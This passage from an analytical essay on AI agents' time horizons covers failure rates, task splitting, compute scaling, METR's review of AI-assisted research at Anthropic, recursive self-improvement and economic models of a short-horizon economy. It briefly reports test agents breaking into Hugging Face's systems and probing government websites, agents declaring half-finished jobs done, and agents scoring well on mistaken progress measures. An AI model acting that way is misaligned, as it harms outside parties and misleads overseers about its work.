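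k can also reflect the mix of tasks, not just what happens during a task. Suppose an agent attempts equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, with a constant 5% chance of failing in each hour on the easy ones and 50% on the hard ones. It succeeds on about 73% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, the agent would succeed on 53% of two-hour tasks and 28% of four-hour tasks, but it actually succeeds on 58% and 44%. Fitting a single curve to these results makes the agent look steadier as it works, but only because the hard tasks tend to fail early, leaving mostly easy ones.

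*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no amount of data of this kind can distinguish between the explanations. If the 80% horizon on METR's logistic curve is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the same curve could come from failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task, depending on how much the tasks differ. Ord himself raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. The proof rests mostly on established results in statistics, so it is the most secure part of Zhao's work.

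Repeated runs can help show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. They differ a lot if an agent nearly always passes some and nearly always fails others, and less if its results vary from run to run on the same task. Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling failure rate. For five leading models on METR's original suite, the evidence pointed towards a rising one. This evidence weakened on the January suite, and it disappeared for the leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed.

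This part of the work relies on several assumptions that the data can't verify, including that a long task is like a short one continued for longer. Zhao notes that the apparent rise could also arise because human time understates how quickly tasks get harder for AI. Only an experiment that stopped the same tasks at several points could distinguish the two explanations. The preprint has a single author, and AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, though Zhao reports checking the results personally.

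The dispute affects the length of the short-horizon period mainly by changing the delay between the 50% and 99% horizons, rather than how fast they grow. According to Ord, k has hardly changed as models have improved, while the overall failure rate has fallen. If so, both horizons double equally often whichever curve is right. But the 99% horizon is about six doublings behind if the failure rate is constant during a task, and about ten behind if k is 0.6. At the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November, the delay would be nearly two years in the first case and about three in the second.

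### Learning on the job, memory and changing goals

Reducing errors will not be enough if long work requires something that current models can't do at all. Cotra's main example was learning from little experience. DeepMind's AlphaStar trained on about 400,000 subjective years of the strategy game StarCraft, while professional players train for a few years. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading and was still less useful than a person in almost any job. An employee improves at a job within weeks, from a few dozen examples, and a firm can't give an AI employee thousands of years of practice.

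The gap partly reflects an unfair comparison, because these game-playing systems began with no knowledge. Hilton and colleagues estimated that even a very large network would need 100 to 1,000 times as much Dota 2 practice as a person, but they expected a smaller gap for models that have already learned useful concepts, as modern language models have. In 2020, Cotra noted that no model could learn to play a new video game within minutes or hours, as a person can. ARC-AGI-3 now tests a very similar ability, and scores on it have risen sharply.

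Learning a job over six months differs from learning a game in one sitting. A language model learns within a session from the text in front of it, called the context, and loses what it learned when the session ends unless other software saves it. Continual learning is the ability to keep improving from experience after training. *agent economics a botec on feasibility*, a post on an Effective Altruism forum, argues that reliable long tasks need a breakthrough in continual learning, which it reports some people place 5 to 20 years away. These estimates are little more than guesses because nobody has made the discovery yet, but they provide one of the few direct arguments that short-horizon-only AI will last a long time.

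*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, separates three things that people often confuse. A task has a long horizon if it takes many steps. A model has a long context if it can attend to a lot of text at once. A system has long-term memory if information from one session is still available in a later one. A model may have a very long context and still retain nothing from earlier sessions. The survey describes agents that lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done or drift away from their original goal.

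External notes are the usual remedy. The scaffold around the model can save a record of decisions, summarise old work and give the agent the relevant parts when it resumes. Chen and colleagues report that the same model can complete measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. METR saw only small differences between its two testing systems, but its tasks lasted hours, and good notes should matter more on tasks that take weeks.

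Notes work better for facts than for skill. An agent can write down that a customer dislikes phone calls, but a salesperson's sense of when a customer is about to leave is harder to write down. Summaries can also omit a detail that matters a month later, and the agent has no way to notice the omission. Developers could instead train the model further on its own work, but that raises the feedback problem again, because someone has to decide which work was good.

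Changing goals have received less attention. Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state with a criterion for completion that someone can check, which is reasonable for research but excludes much of what managers do. If a client announces a new requirement, an agent can add it to its notes, but it is harder for the agent to infer from weak early sales that the product is wrong. Developers can write training tasks whose instructions change halfway through, but they can only include the kinds of change they think of.

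### Splitting long tasks into checked pieces

A developer who can't extend an agent's horizon may be able to shorten the tasks instead. Cotra described training a model to carry out short steps of reasoning, combining many steps to reach a difficult decision, and then training the model to imitate the result. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, improved in roughly this way, searching many moves ahead and learning from the outcome. More simply, a firm can give agents separate pieces of a project and check each piece before the next begins.

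If an agent fails at a constant rate and a task isn't split into shorter ones, the expected cost of a success grows exponentially with the task's length, whereas a person's wages grow in proportion to it. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed at a 128-hour task about once in 256 attempts, because the task lasts for eight half-lives. *agent economics a botec on feasibility* concludes from this exponential growth that cheaper AI would hardly move the boundary between tasks that are worth giving to agents and those that aren't.

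That boundary depends on the agent retrying the whole task after each failure. Suppose instead that the 128 hours split cleanly into 64 two-hour pieces, and that someone can tell at once whether each piece has succeeded. The agent completes each piece on about 92% of attempts, so if it retries only the failed pieces, it does only about 9% more work than if it never failed. Its cost then grows in proportion to the task's length, as a person's does.

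The benefit of splitting a task depends on how the failure rate varies. The next table compares ways of attempting a 16-hour task that an agent completes half the time. The figures for retries assume that a check catches every failure.

| Failure rate within a task | Whole task, one retry | Eight pieces, no checks | Eight pieces, each checked and retried once if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 75% | 20% | 77% |
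| Constant | 75% | 50% | 95% |
| Rising (k = 1.5) | 75% | 78% | 99% |

If agents become less likely to fail as they work, each fresh agent on a split task starts in the early stage, when failure is most likely. *on economics of a s i agents*, another forum post, therefore argues that dividing a long plan among several agents is strictly worse than letting one agent retry it. The table partly supports this, because with a falling failure rate the eight checked pieces do hardly better than retrying the whole task. But if the apparent fall comes from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Zhao's proof allows, starting afresh does not raise the risk of failure, and splitting helps a great deal.

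The check matters even more, because with a constant failure rate, a check that misses half of the failures reduces the 95% in the table to 69%. Retries also help only when a second attempt can go differently, which it can't if the agent always misunderstands the piece. GPT-5 failed every run on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon.

Splitting a long task works well when the pieces are independent and a program can check each one, as when agents translate a large program module by module. It works badly when two pieces pass their own tests but don't fit together, because the error appears only at the end and nobody knows which piece to redo. It also works badly when an early piece is deciding what to build, because every later piece depends on that decision and no check can show on the first day that it was right.

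Chen and colleagues describe a related risk. A single pass or fail at the end of a long task gives little information, so researchers increasingly score intermediate steps, both to train agents and to evaluate them. If training and evaluation use the same mistaken measure of progress, an agent can score well on both without advancing the project.

### Which obstacles could cause a plateau

Accumulating errors mostly imply slower growth in the time horizon, because an expensive halving of the error rate delays the next doubling but doesn't prevent it. The horizon would plateau only if the error rate stopped falling. Suppose an agent fails 1.1% of its steps, and 0.1 percentage points of that come from misunderstandings that no training removes. Halving the rest raises its 50% horizon from 63 steps to 115, but the horizon can never exceed about 693. METR's data show no such ceiling so far, but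 the tasks in its suite have precise instructions, which make misunderstandings least likely.

The computation needed for long-horizon training also implies a slower rise in task horizons, as long as more computation can provide the feedback. Each tenfold increase in horizon might need up to ten times more computation, so each doubling would take longer, though training on gradually longer tasks should reduce the extra computation needed. This applies to coding, mathematics and anything else that a developer can simulate quickly.

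Work that gets its feedback from the real world is different because it is limited by calendar time. A company could run a thousand AI-led product launches at once and learn a thousand outcomes in a year, but it would need another year to test the lessons, and ten rounds would take a decade. If skill from quickly checked work did not carry over, AI could remain poor at such judgments for a long time while its time horizon on software kept doubling.

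People face the same delay, though. An experienced product manager may have seen only ten launches, and ten were enough because the manager already knew a great deal about customers, money and colleagues and could learn a lot from each one. Slow feedback causes a lasting plateau only for a learner that needs far more examples than a person does. The argument for decades of short-horizon-only AI depends most heavily on AI remaining that kind of learner. Evidence of learning within a single session, such as the ARC-AGI-3 scores, is not yet enough to tell whether it will for work that lasts months.

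## Compute, spending and AI-assisted research

Companies can make agents better by training them with more compute or by using the same compute more efficiently. Researchers often combine the two into a measure called effective compute, which Epoch AI describes as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A method that halves the compute a model needs to reach some ability is therefore equivalent to doubling training compute. If errors fall as slowly with more compute as Fogelson and colleagues estimate, better methods, above all reinforcement learning, probably explain most of the recent growth in time horizons. How long the short-horizon period lasts depends partly on whether companies can keep finding gains of this size.

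### A boost that can happen only once

Until 2024, companies used most of their training computation for pretraining and very little for reinforcement learning. A company could therefore give reinforcement learning ten or a hundred times as much computation mostly by moving chips from pretraining. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, its computation can grow only as fast as the company's total computation. Time horizons should then grow more slowly.

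In this example, with invented numbers, total training computation grows fourfold every year, and reinforcement learning's share of it rises to half and stays there.

| Year | Total training computation | Share for reinforcement learning | Computation for reinforcement learning | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 1 | |
| 1 | 400 | 10% | 40 | 40 times |
| 2 | 1,600 | 50% | 800 | 20 times |
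| 3 | 6,400 | 50% | 3,200 | 4 times |

The compute used for reinforcement learning doubles almost ten times in the first two years and only twice in the third. If the growth of time horizons slowed by the same factor, a doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to about nine months.

That would be a slowdown, not a plateau, because the horizon would still grow more than 2.5-fold a year. The boost also leaves a permanent gain. If horizons double every three and a half months instead of every seven for two years, they end up about ten times longer than they would have been, the same gain as two more years at the slower rate.

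Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) are more optimistic in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They report that reinforcement learning brought large gains on questions with easily checked answers, largely without bigger training runs. To them, this suggests that developers have more clever techniques to discover and that AI is more likely to keep improving than to level off. But the one-time-boost argument also implies such gains, since developers can shift chips to reinforcement learning without giving up much else while its share of compute is small. The two views differ on whether another method as good as reinforcement learning will arrive in time to replace it, which nobody can know in advance.

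Measurements from 2026 so far give the argument little support. People who made it early in the year expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, but the doubling time METR reported in November was still close to the short doubling time of the previous two years. The 50% horizon calculated from OpenAI's records also more than doubled between March and October. OpenAI's 80% horizon was nearly flat, which looks more like the predicted slowdown, but the argument doesn't explain why one horizon would slow without the other.

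The slowdown could still come in 2027. Companies do not publish what share of their computation goes to reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to the point where that share stops rising.

### Chips, money and the price of a long run

Once the share stops rising, a company that wants faster progress must buy more computation or use it better. A company that spends $1 billion on training this year and quadruples its spending every year would reach $1 trillion in five years. Cheaper chips and better software would lower the bill, but it would still grow very quickly. Time is also a limit. A company can move chips between projects in days, but a new data centre and the power to run it usually take more than a year.

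Revenue pays for some of this. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first three months of 2026, and describes its longer-term trend as tenfold growth a year. Even tenfold growth can't last long, because three years of it would turn $10 billion a year into $10 trillion, roughly a third of US GDP. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing this fast once it has taken most of the market.

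Running the agents is becoming expensive too. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay, up 62% from September. That comes to about $600,000 over a working year. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, up 105%. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but usage can't keep growing at this rate, since twelve more months of 62% monthly growth would bring the median to about $780,000 a day.

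The cost of a task can grow faster than its length because an agent rereads its earlier work as it goes along. Suppose each step adds 1,000 words to the record and the agent reads the whole record before the next step. A run of 100 steps involves reading about 5 million words, while a run of 1,000 steps involves reading about 500 million, or 100 times as many. If the scaffold summarises old work so that the record never exceeds 100,000 words, the longer run involves reading about 95 million words, or 19 times as many as the shorter one. Developers can also store the results of earlier reading, which makes rereading cheaper but not free. Summaries lose detail, so on a month-long project developers may have to choose between paying for more rereading and letting the agent lose information.

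These costs could prolong the short-horizon period even if training keeps working. Firms would have no reason to give a month-long task to an agent whose attempts cost more than a month of an employee's time, especially if someone has to check the result. Prices for a given ability tend to fall, though, so high costs are more likely to delay the shift to longer tasks by a year or two than by decades.

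### METR's review of Anthropic

The one-time boost and the limits on spending would both slow progress unless something else sped it up, most likely AI that helps with AI research. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was helping, and METR published its report on 5 November.

The review had unusually deep access. Zvi quotes METR's list of the material, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training computation in many areas, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

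Since October 2025, the scores have grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR reached a similar overall judgment for well-specified tasks only, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's highly uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress. If that is right, progress without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, but thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

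Devoting a larger share of training computation to reinforcement learning could be one of those causes, since a company can do this without increasing the total. METR also noted that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive than it was. If Anthropic was late to expand reinforcement learning, for example, some of its acceleration was a one-time boost that other companies had already had.

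The evidence depends heavily on unreleased models. According to Zvi, the record of released models can still be read as steady growth with one jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October.

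Anthropic's staff think AI helps them far more than these figures suggest. In informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model estimated on average that they were 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain need not speed up the whole company. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents, but that Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

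METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and found no evidence that any of them would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It said it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. The finding also doesn't rule out a plateau after those 12 months.

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and took out most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions and say whether they depended on the missing material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the redacted details were commercially sensitive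 and could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

There are still reasons to take the result seriously. According to Zvi, METR's researchers had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they changed their minds. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that some of the team disagreed with each other, and that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

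Faster research could shorten the short-horizon period considerably. The nine or so doublings between OpenAI's 80% horizon and a month of work would take more than five years at seven months each. They would take about four years if they came 1.3 times as fast, and a little under three at 1.9 times. But METR's index consists mostly of tasks that are easy to check, and the doublings that matter here are on real work. Faster research would shorten the period much less if it mainly improved scores on tasks AI already does well.

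### Larger budgets or a feedback loop

The 80% credited to AI does not explain why AI contributed so much. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, points out that besides training models, companies use computation to run agents that write software, design experiments and generate training data. Every leading company has greatly increased its use of computation for agents since METR's baseline period. The essay also mentions sceptics who think Anthropic's spending on computation has grown even faster than its models' abilities.

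This objection does not contradict METR's finding, because when a company doubles the number of agents it runs, the extra progress comes from both AI and a larger budget. But it does affect how long the speed-up can last. A company can keep gaining from better agents for as long as they improve, but it can gain from running more of them only until it can't afford any more. OpenAI's figures for October suggest that this second source of gains is growing very fast. The public version of the report leaves out Anthropic's spending data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain comes from each source.

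A lot then depends on how well AI labour can make up for a shortage of computation for experiments. An agent may propose a hundred ideas in the time a person takes to propose one, but the company still needs chips to test them. A common way for economists to describe this is

research speed = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here L is the amount of research labour, from people and AI, and C is the computation used for experiments, both set to 1 at the start. The parameter ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the scarcer input limits the result. The table shows what happens when only labour increases.

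| How labour and computation combine | Speed with 12 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Each is a poor replacement for the other (ρ = −1) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| In between (ρ close to 0) | 3.5 | 32 |
| Each is a good replacement for the other (ρ = 0.5) | 5.0 | about 270 |

In the first row, AI labour can at most double the speed of research unless the company also gets more computation. Anthropic's staff report 12 times the productivity and METR estimates 1.9 times the progress, which fits that row well. But the staff figure may be much too high. If AI had multiplied research labour by only 3.6, the middle row would give the same 1.9, and there would be far more acceleration to come. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fitted models of this kind to data from AI companies, but one version implied that labour and computation replace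 each other well, and another implied that they do not.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next version, could keep accelerating by itself. They measure each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI makes research 0.5% faster, and research that is 1% faster improves AI by 0.8%. The product of the two elasticities is 0.4, so the first 1% leads to another 0.4%, then 0.16%, and so on until the total approaches about 1.7%. Progress is faster than it would be without the loop, but the acceleration fades. If the product were above 1, every round would add more than the one before, and progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding people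 and chips.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate from existing data that the loops are not yet strong enough for that, though they seem to be getting stronger. Naam is more sceptical and estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts the product between 0.1 and 0.2.

METR's figures allow a rough comparison. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, it made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which corresponds to a product of about 0.4. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times gives products from about 0.2 to 0.5. This assumes that progress has settled at its new rate, which is doubtful when the use of agents is growing so quickly. Even so, the whole range is below 1, though mostly above Naam's estimate, which predates METR's report.

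Two of the nine economists on the Cunningham paper work at METR, and METR (2026) explains that they studied the question to find out whether to expect AI's abilities to accelerate. Their distinction between narrow and broad abilities matters most for the short-horizon period, because AI may become better at raising scores in AI research without becoming much better at other valuable work.

AI-assisted research could widen that gap. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can write large numbers of mathematics problems, keep the ones whose answers check out and use them to train its successors. This doesn't work for product launches, because no program can check whether an imaginary launch would have succeeded. Some work inside AI companies is equally hard to hand over to AI. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*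 gives the example of negotiating to acquire a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised.

People also still make most of the important choices at Anthropic. Its staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish summarised METR's view as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Hyperdimensional similarly points out that someone has to specify "well-specified tasks", and suggests that it is usually a person. Even if AI does every specified task faster, AI research can still depend on people for long-horizon work, much as the rest of the economy does.

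### Slowing down on purpose

Companies and governments could also prolong the short-horizon period by deciding to slow down. A chart of time horizons could then look the same as if AI had run into a technical obstacle.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some AI training in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, reports that the company then paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Later in September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed government websites. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training.

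The calls to slow down went further than the pauses. In June, Anthropic called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most capable models. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed.

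A short pause alone would make little difference. If broad automation were eight doublings away and each took four months, it would arrive in 32 months. A two-month pause would add at most two months, and perhaps less, because researchers could keep improving their methods while training runs were on hold. Halving the pace for the whole period would add another 32 months. Only a lasting slowdown could make the transition long enough for people to plan a career around, and that would require companies to go slower for years while their rivals had a reason to speed up.

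There was little sign of a slowdown by the autumn. Anthropic finished training another model in September or October, about the time of Amodei's essay, and METR estimated that the company was still improving its models at about twice the old rate in October. Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down together, so Anthropic did not quite break a promise by continuing, but it shows that a call alone changes little. Anthropic was also preparing to sell its shares to the public in November, which gave it a strong reason to keep its products ahead. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about two months after its September pause.

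The time OpenAI's researchers recorded on safety and alignment (making AI do what people intend) rose by 77% from January to September, and it grew faster after the Hugging Face break-in. Some of these researchers moved from other research, which may slightly slow the development of new abilities. But better safety work could shorten the short-horizon period, because firms are more willing to give long tasks to agents they trust.

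Restrictions could lengthen the short-horizon period without affecting training. Agents that run for days without supervision have more opportunities to do damage, so a company or regulator might allow a model to do long tasks in the laboratory but require customers to approve its work every hour. Companies can also keep their best models for internal use, as Anthropic did with the three models that METR reviewed. The public would then still have short-horizon-only AI after companies had models that could do longer tasks, and benchmark results for released models would not show the difference.

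## Economic models and data on short-horizon AI

If AI's time horizon stopped growing, for technical reasons or because companies and governments held it back, the economy could settle into a state where AI did the short tasks and people did the long ones. Economists have models of how rich such an economy would be, how fast it would grow and who would receive the income. The models cannot predict whether AI will learn to do the long tasks, because each is built on an assumption about that. They are useful for working out what each assumption implies, and whether data on firms and jobs could distinguish between these assumptions.

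### What free short tasks are worth

In task-based models, output comes from many tasks, each done by a person or a machine. Suppose a software company employs 100 people. Eighty do short tasks such as fixing bugs, and the other 20 do long work, deciding what to build and coordinating the projects. If AI takes over the short tasks at no cost and all 100 people do the long work, the company can make at most five times as many products, because each product still takes the same amount of long work.

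More generally, suppose that short tasks take up a share s of all labour and become free, and that long tasks have to grow in proportion to output. The most that output can rise is

new output / old output = 1 / (1 − s)

Output doubles if short tasks were half of the work, and rises fivefold if they were four-fifths.

The rise happens only once, because when short tasks already cost nothing, better AI for them adds nothing. After that, output per person grows only as people get better at the long tasks. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that people's own productivity at a given task rises by 0.5% a year. At that rate, output per person would take about 140 years to double.

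The one-time rise could still be spread over decades. A fivefold increase over 20 years is growth of 8.4% a year, about four times the long-run US rate. Very fast growth would therefore not prove that AI had begun to do long tasks.

In the formula, output also depends heavily on whether AI's share, s, keeps growing. Raising s from 80% to 90% doubles output, and raising it from 90% to 95% doubles it again. The short-horizon economy is lasting if s stops rising for good, and temporary if s stops for only a few years. Output would look the same in both cases until AI started on longer tasks.

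The example assumes the 80 people who used to fix bugs can do the long work. If none of them can, the company makes no more products than before. The 20 people with the scarce skill could then earn up to five times as much, while the other 80 would lose their jobs. If AI stays short-horizon, the result could therefore be very good or very bad for most workers, depending on how many can learn to run a project.

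### Weak links

Economists call a task a weak link if a shortage of it limits output however plentiful everything else is. Jones and Tonetti measure this effect with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, as in the software company. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task is enough to make output unlimited. They set σ to 0.3, based on studies of how firms replace labour with capital.

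They calculate that if some tasks become free while the amount of every other task stays the same, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP spent on those tasks. Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would make the economy about 2% richer if σ were one half, and less if σ were 0.3. Cognitive work is estimated at a third of GDP, and making it unlimited and free would add only 18%.

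These gains are smaller than 1/(1 − s) would suggest because nobody changes jobs in this calculation. The table compares the possibilities for an economy where people initially do all the work. The last column uses an extension of Jones and Tonetti's formula that lets people change jobs.

| Share of work that becomes free | People stay in their old tasks (σ = 0.3) | People move to the remaining tasks, fixed proportions | People move, some substitution (σ = 0.3) |
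|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| One half | 1.3 times | 2 times | 2.7 times |
| Four fifths | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times |

The limit of 1/(1 − s) is therefore strict only if tasks must be done in fixed proportions. A little substitution between tasks raises the limit, but every figure in the table is still a one-time gain.

Historical data give some support for a low σ. Computers have become vastly more powerful since 2000, but their share of US business income fell from about 4.3% to 3.0%, as one would expect if cheap computing can't replace the other things a firm needs. Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 while their existing machines kept improving, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. If that is right, an economy whose AI never moved beyond short tasks would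 lose its main source of growth.

The estimate depends on which tasks firms automated in each decade. Jones and Tonetti got this information from ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". If automation was actually half as fast as estimated, machines may have improved barely faster than people. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers may change.

### Whether the weak links are permanent

Jones and Tonetti consider three futures. In the first, there is a small share of tasks that machines can never do. Output rises a great deal as machines take over the rest, and then growth falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. Almost all income eventually goes to labour, because it is the only scarce input. In the second, machines take over every task within a finite time, growth explodes, and almost all income goes to the owners of capital. In the third, which lies between these, some tasks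 always remain for people, but their share shrinks towards zero.

Only the first future, the permanent one, is a steady state for wages and growth, and it requires a strong condition. In the model, firms switch a task to machines when machines become cheaper than people. As people concentrate on fewer tasks, their wages rise, so even a machine that does a task poorly eventually becomes worth using. People keep a task forever only if machines remain completely unable to do it, however much technology improves. AI agents already complete some of the long tasks that researchers give them, so poor reliability alone would not produce the permanent case. Something would have to stop AI from improving, or some tasks would have to inherently require a person.

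Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and looking after a confused patient through the night. Most of these tasks are physical or personal, and none has to take weeks. Weak links like these could hold back growth long after AI can complete month-long projects on a computer, so slow growth in 2040 would not prove that AI was still limited to short tasks.

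In their simulations, the three paths are very hard to tell apart in advance. If machines keep improving at their past pace across US business, the paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, and average income in 2060 is only 13% above the existing trend. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing, growth nears 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. That simulation starts from growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the usual US rate, so it describes an economy that AI has already changed.

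Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a reason to expect the slower path. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test, and the large gains arrive only once machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of this framework but predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects automation earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The main question is how soon AI can do the last tasks, and historical growth rates contain little information about that.

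### Whether human tasks have an upper limit

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, the amount of computation a machine needs to perform each one. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain complexity, and that threshold rises exponentially, as computing power has. Machines can therefore do all human tasks within a finite time if those tasks have a maximum complexity, but otherwise some tasks always remain for people.

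Korinek and Suh rank tasks by the computation they require, not by their length, but long work fits into the ranking. They break teaching economics into small pieces such as preparing slides and reading students' faces, "all while keeping track of the plan". Short-horizon-only AI leaves that kind of tracking to people. If keeping track of the plan takes a finite amount of computation, the short-horizon period is temporary. Korinek and Suh argue that the computation a task requires has a maximum because human brains can do only a finite amount. The argument gives no date, and it leaves out work that is hard because someone has to wait a year for the result.

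They simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No maximum complexity; machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are over |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

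In two of Korinek and Suh's four scenarios, AI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning it can do every task people can. In those two, the short-horizon period is a stage on the way to AGI, and wages fall before that period ends. None of the four scenarios has a fixed division of labour, because Korinek and Suh assume that machines keep advancing. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, people have to keep moving to harder tasks.

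Korinek and Suh's "bout of automation" scenario comes closest to short-horizon-only AI that lasts. If AI suddenly takes over most tasks, the economy doesn't yet have enough chips, power plants and other equipment to do them all, while people crowd into the few remaining tasks. Labour stops being scarce, some people go back to working alongside machines for the same return, and wages collapse even though people still do essential work. In one example, where the economy has ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%. Wages recover once saving and investment have made equipment plentiful and labour scarce again.

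Jones and Tonetti get the opposite result for workers when some tasks are never automated, mainly because the machines in their model keep improving. As machines improve, the output of automated tasks becomes abundant, which raises the value of the people who do the rest. Whether workers do well in a short-horizon economy therefore depends on how quickly AI becomes cheap and plentiful after it becomes capable.

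Korinek and Suh give a formula for long-run wage growth when human tasks have no maximum complexity. The table applies it with the parameters from their simulations.

| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

The exact figures mean little, because they follow from an assumption that a fully automated economy would grow by 18% a year. The more informative result is that faster automation raises wages as long as investment keeps up, and lowers them when it doesn't.

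The outlook for wages is worse if the economy also needs something it can't produce more of, such as land or minerals. That limit constrains investment, and labour eventually stops being scarce even if people always have tasks that machines can't do. The outlook is better if society reserves some jobs for people, such as judge and priest. Enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even after machines could do everything, so people could still do some of the economy's long-horizon work by choice.

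### What adoption data can separate

People may keep the long tasks because AI can't do them, or because firms have been slow to hand them to AI. The formula 1/(1 − s) gives the same output in both cases, so national growth figures can't show which explanation is right, but data on firms, software and jobs might.

The US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share that had used AI in any business function rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in late September and early October 2026. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) calculates an average of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 21.1% for firms with five to nine.

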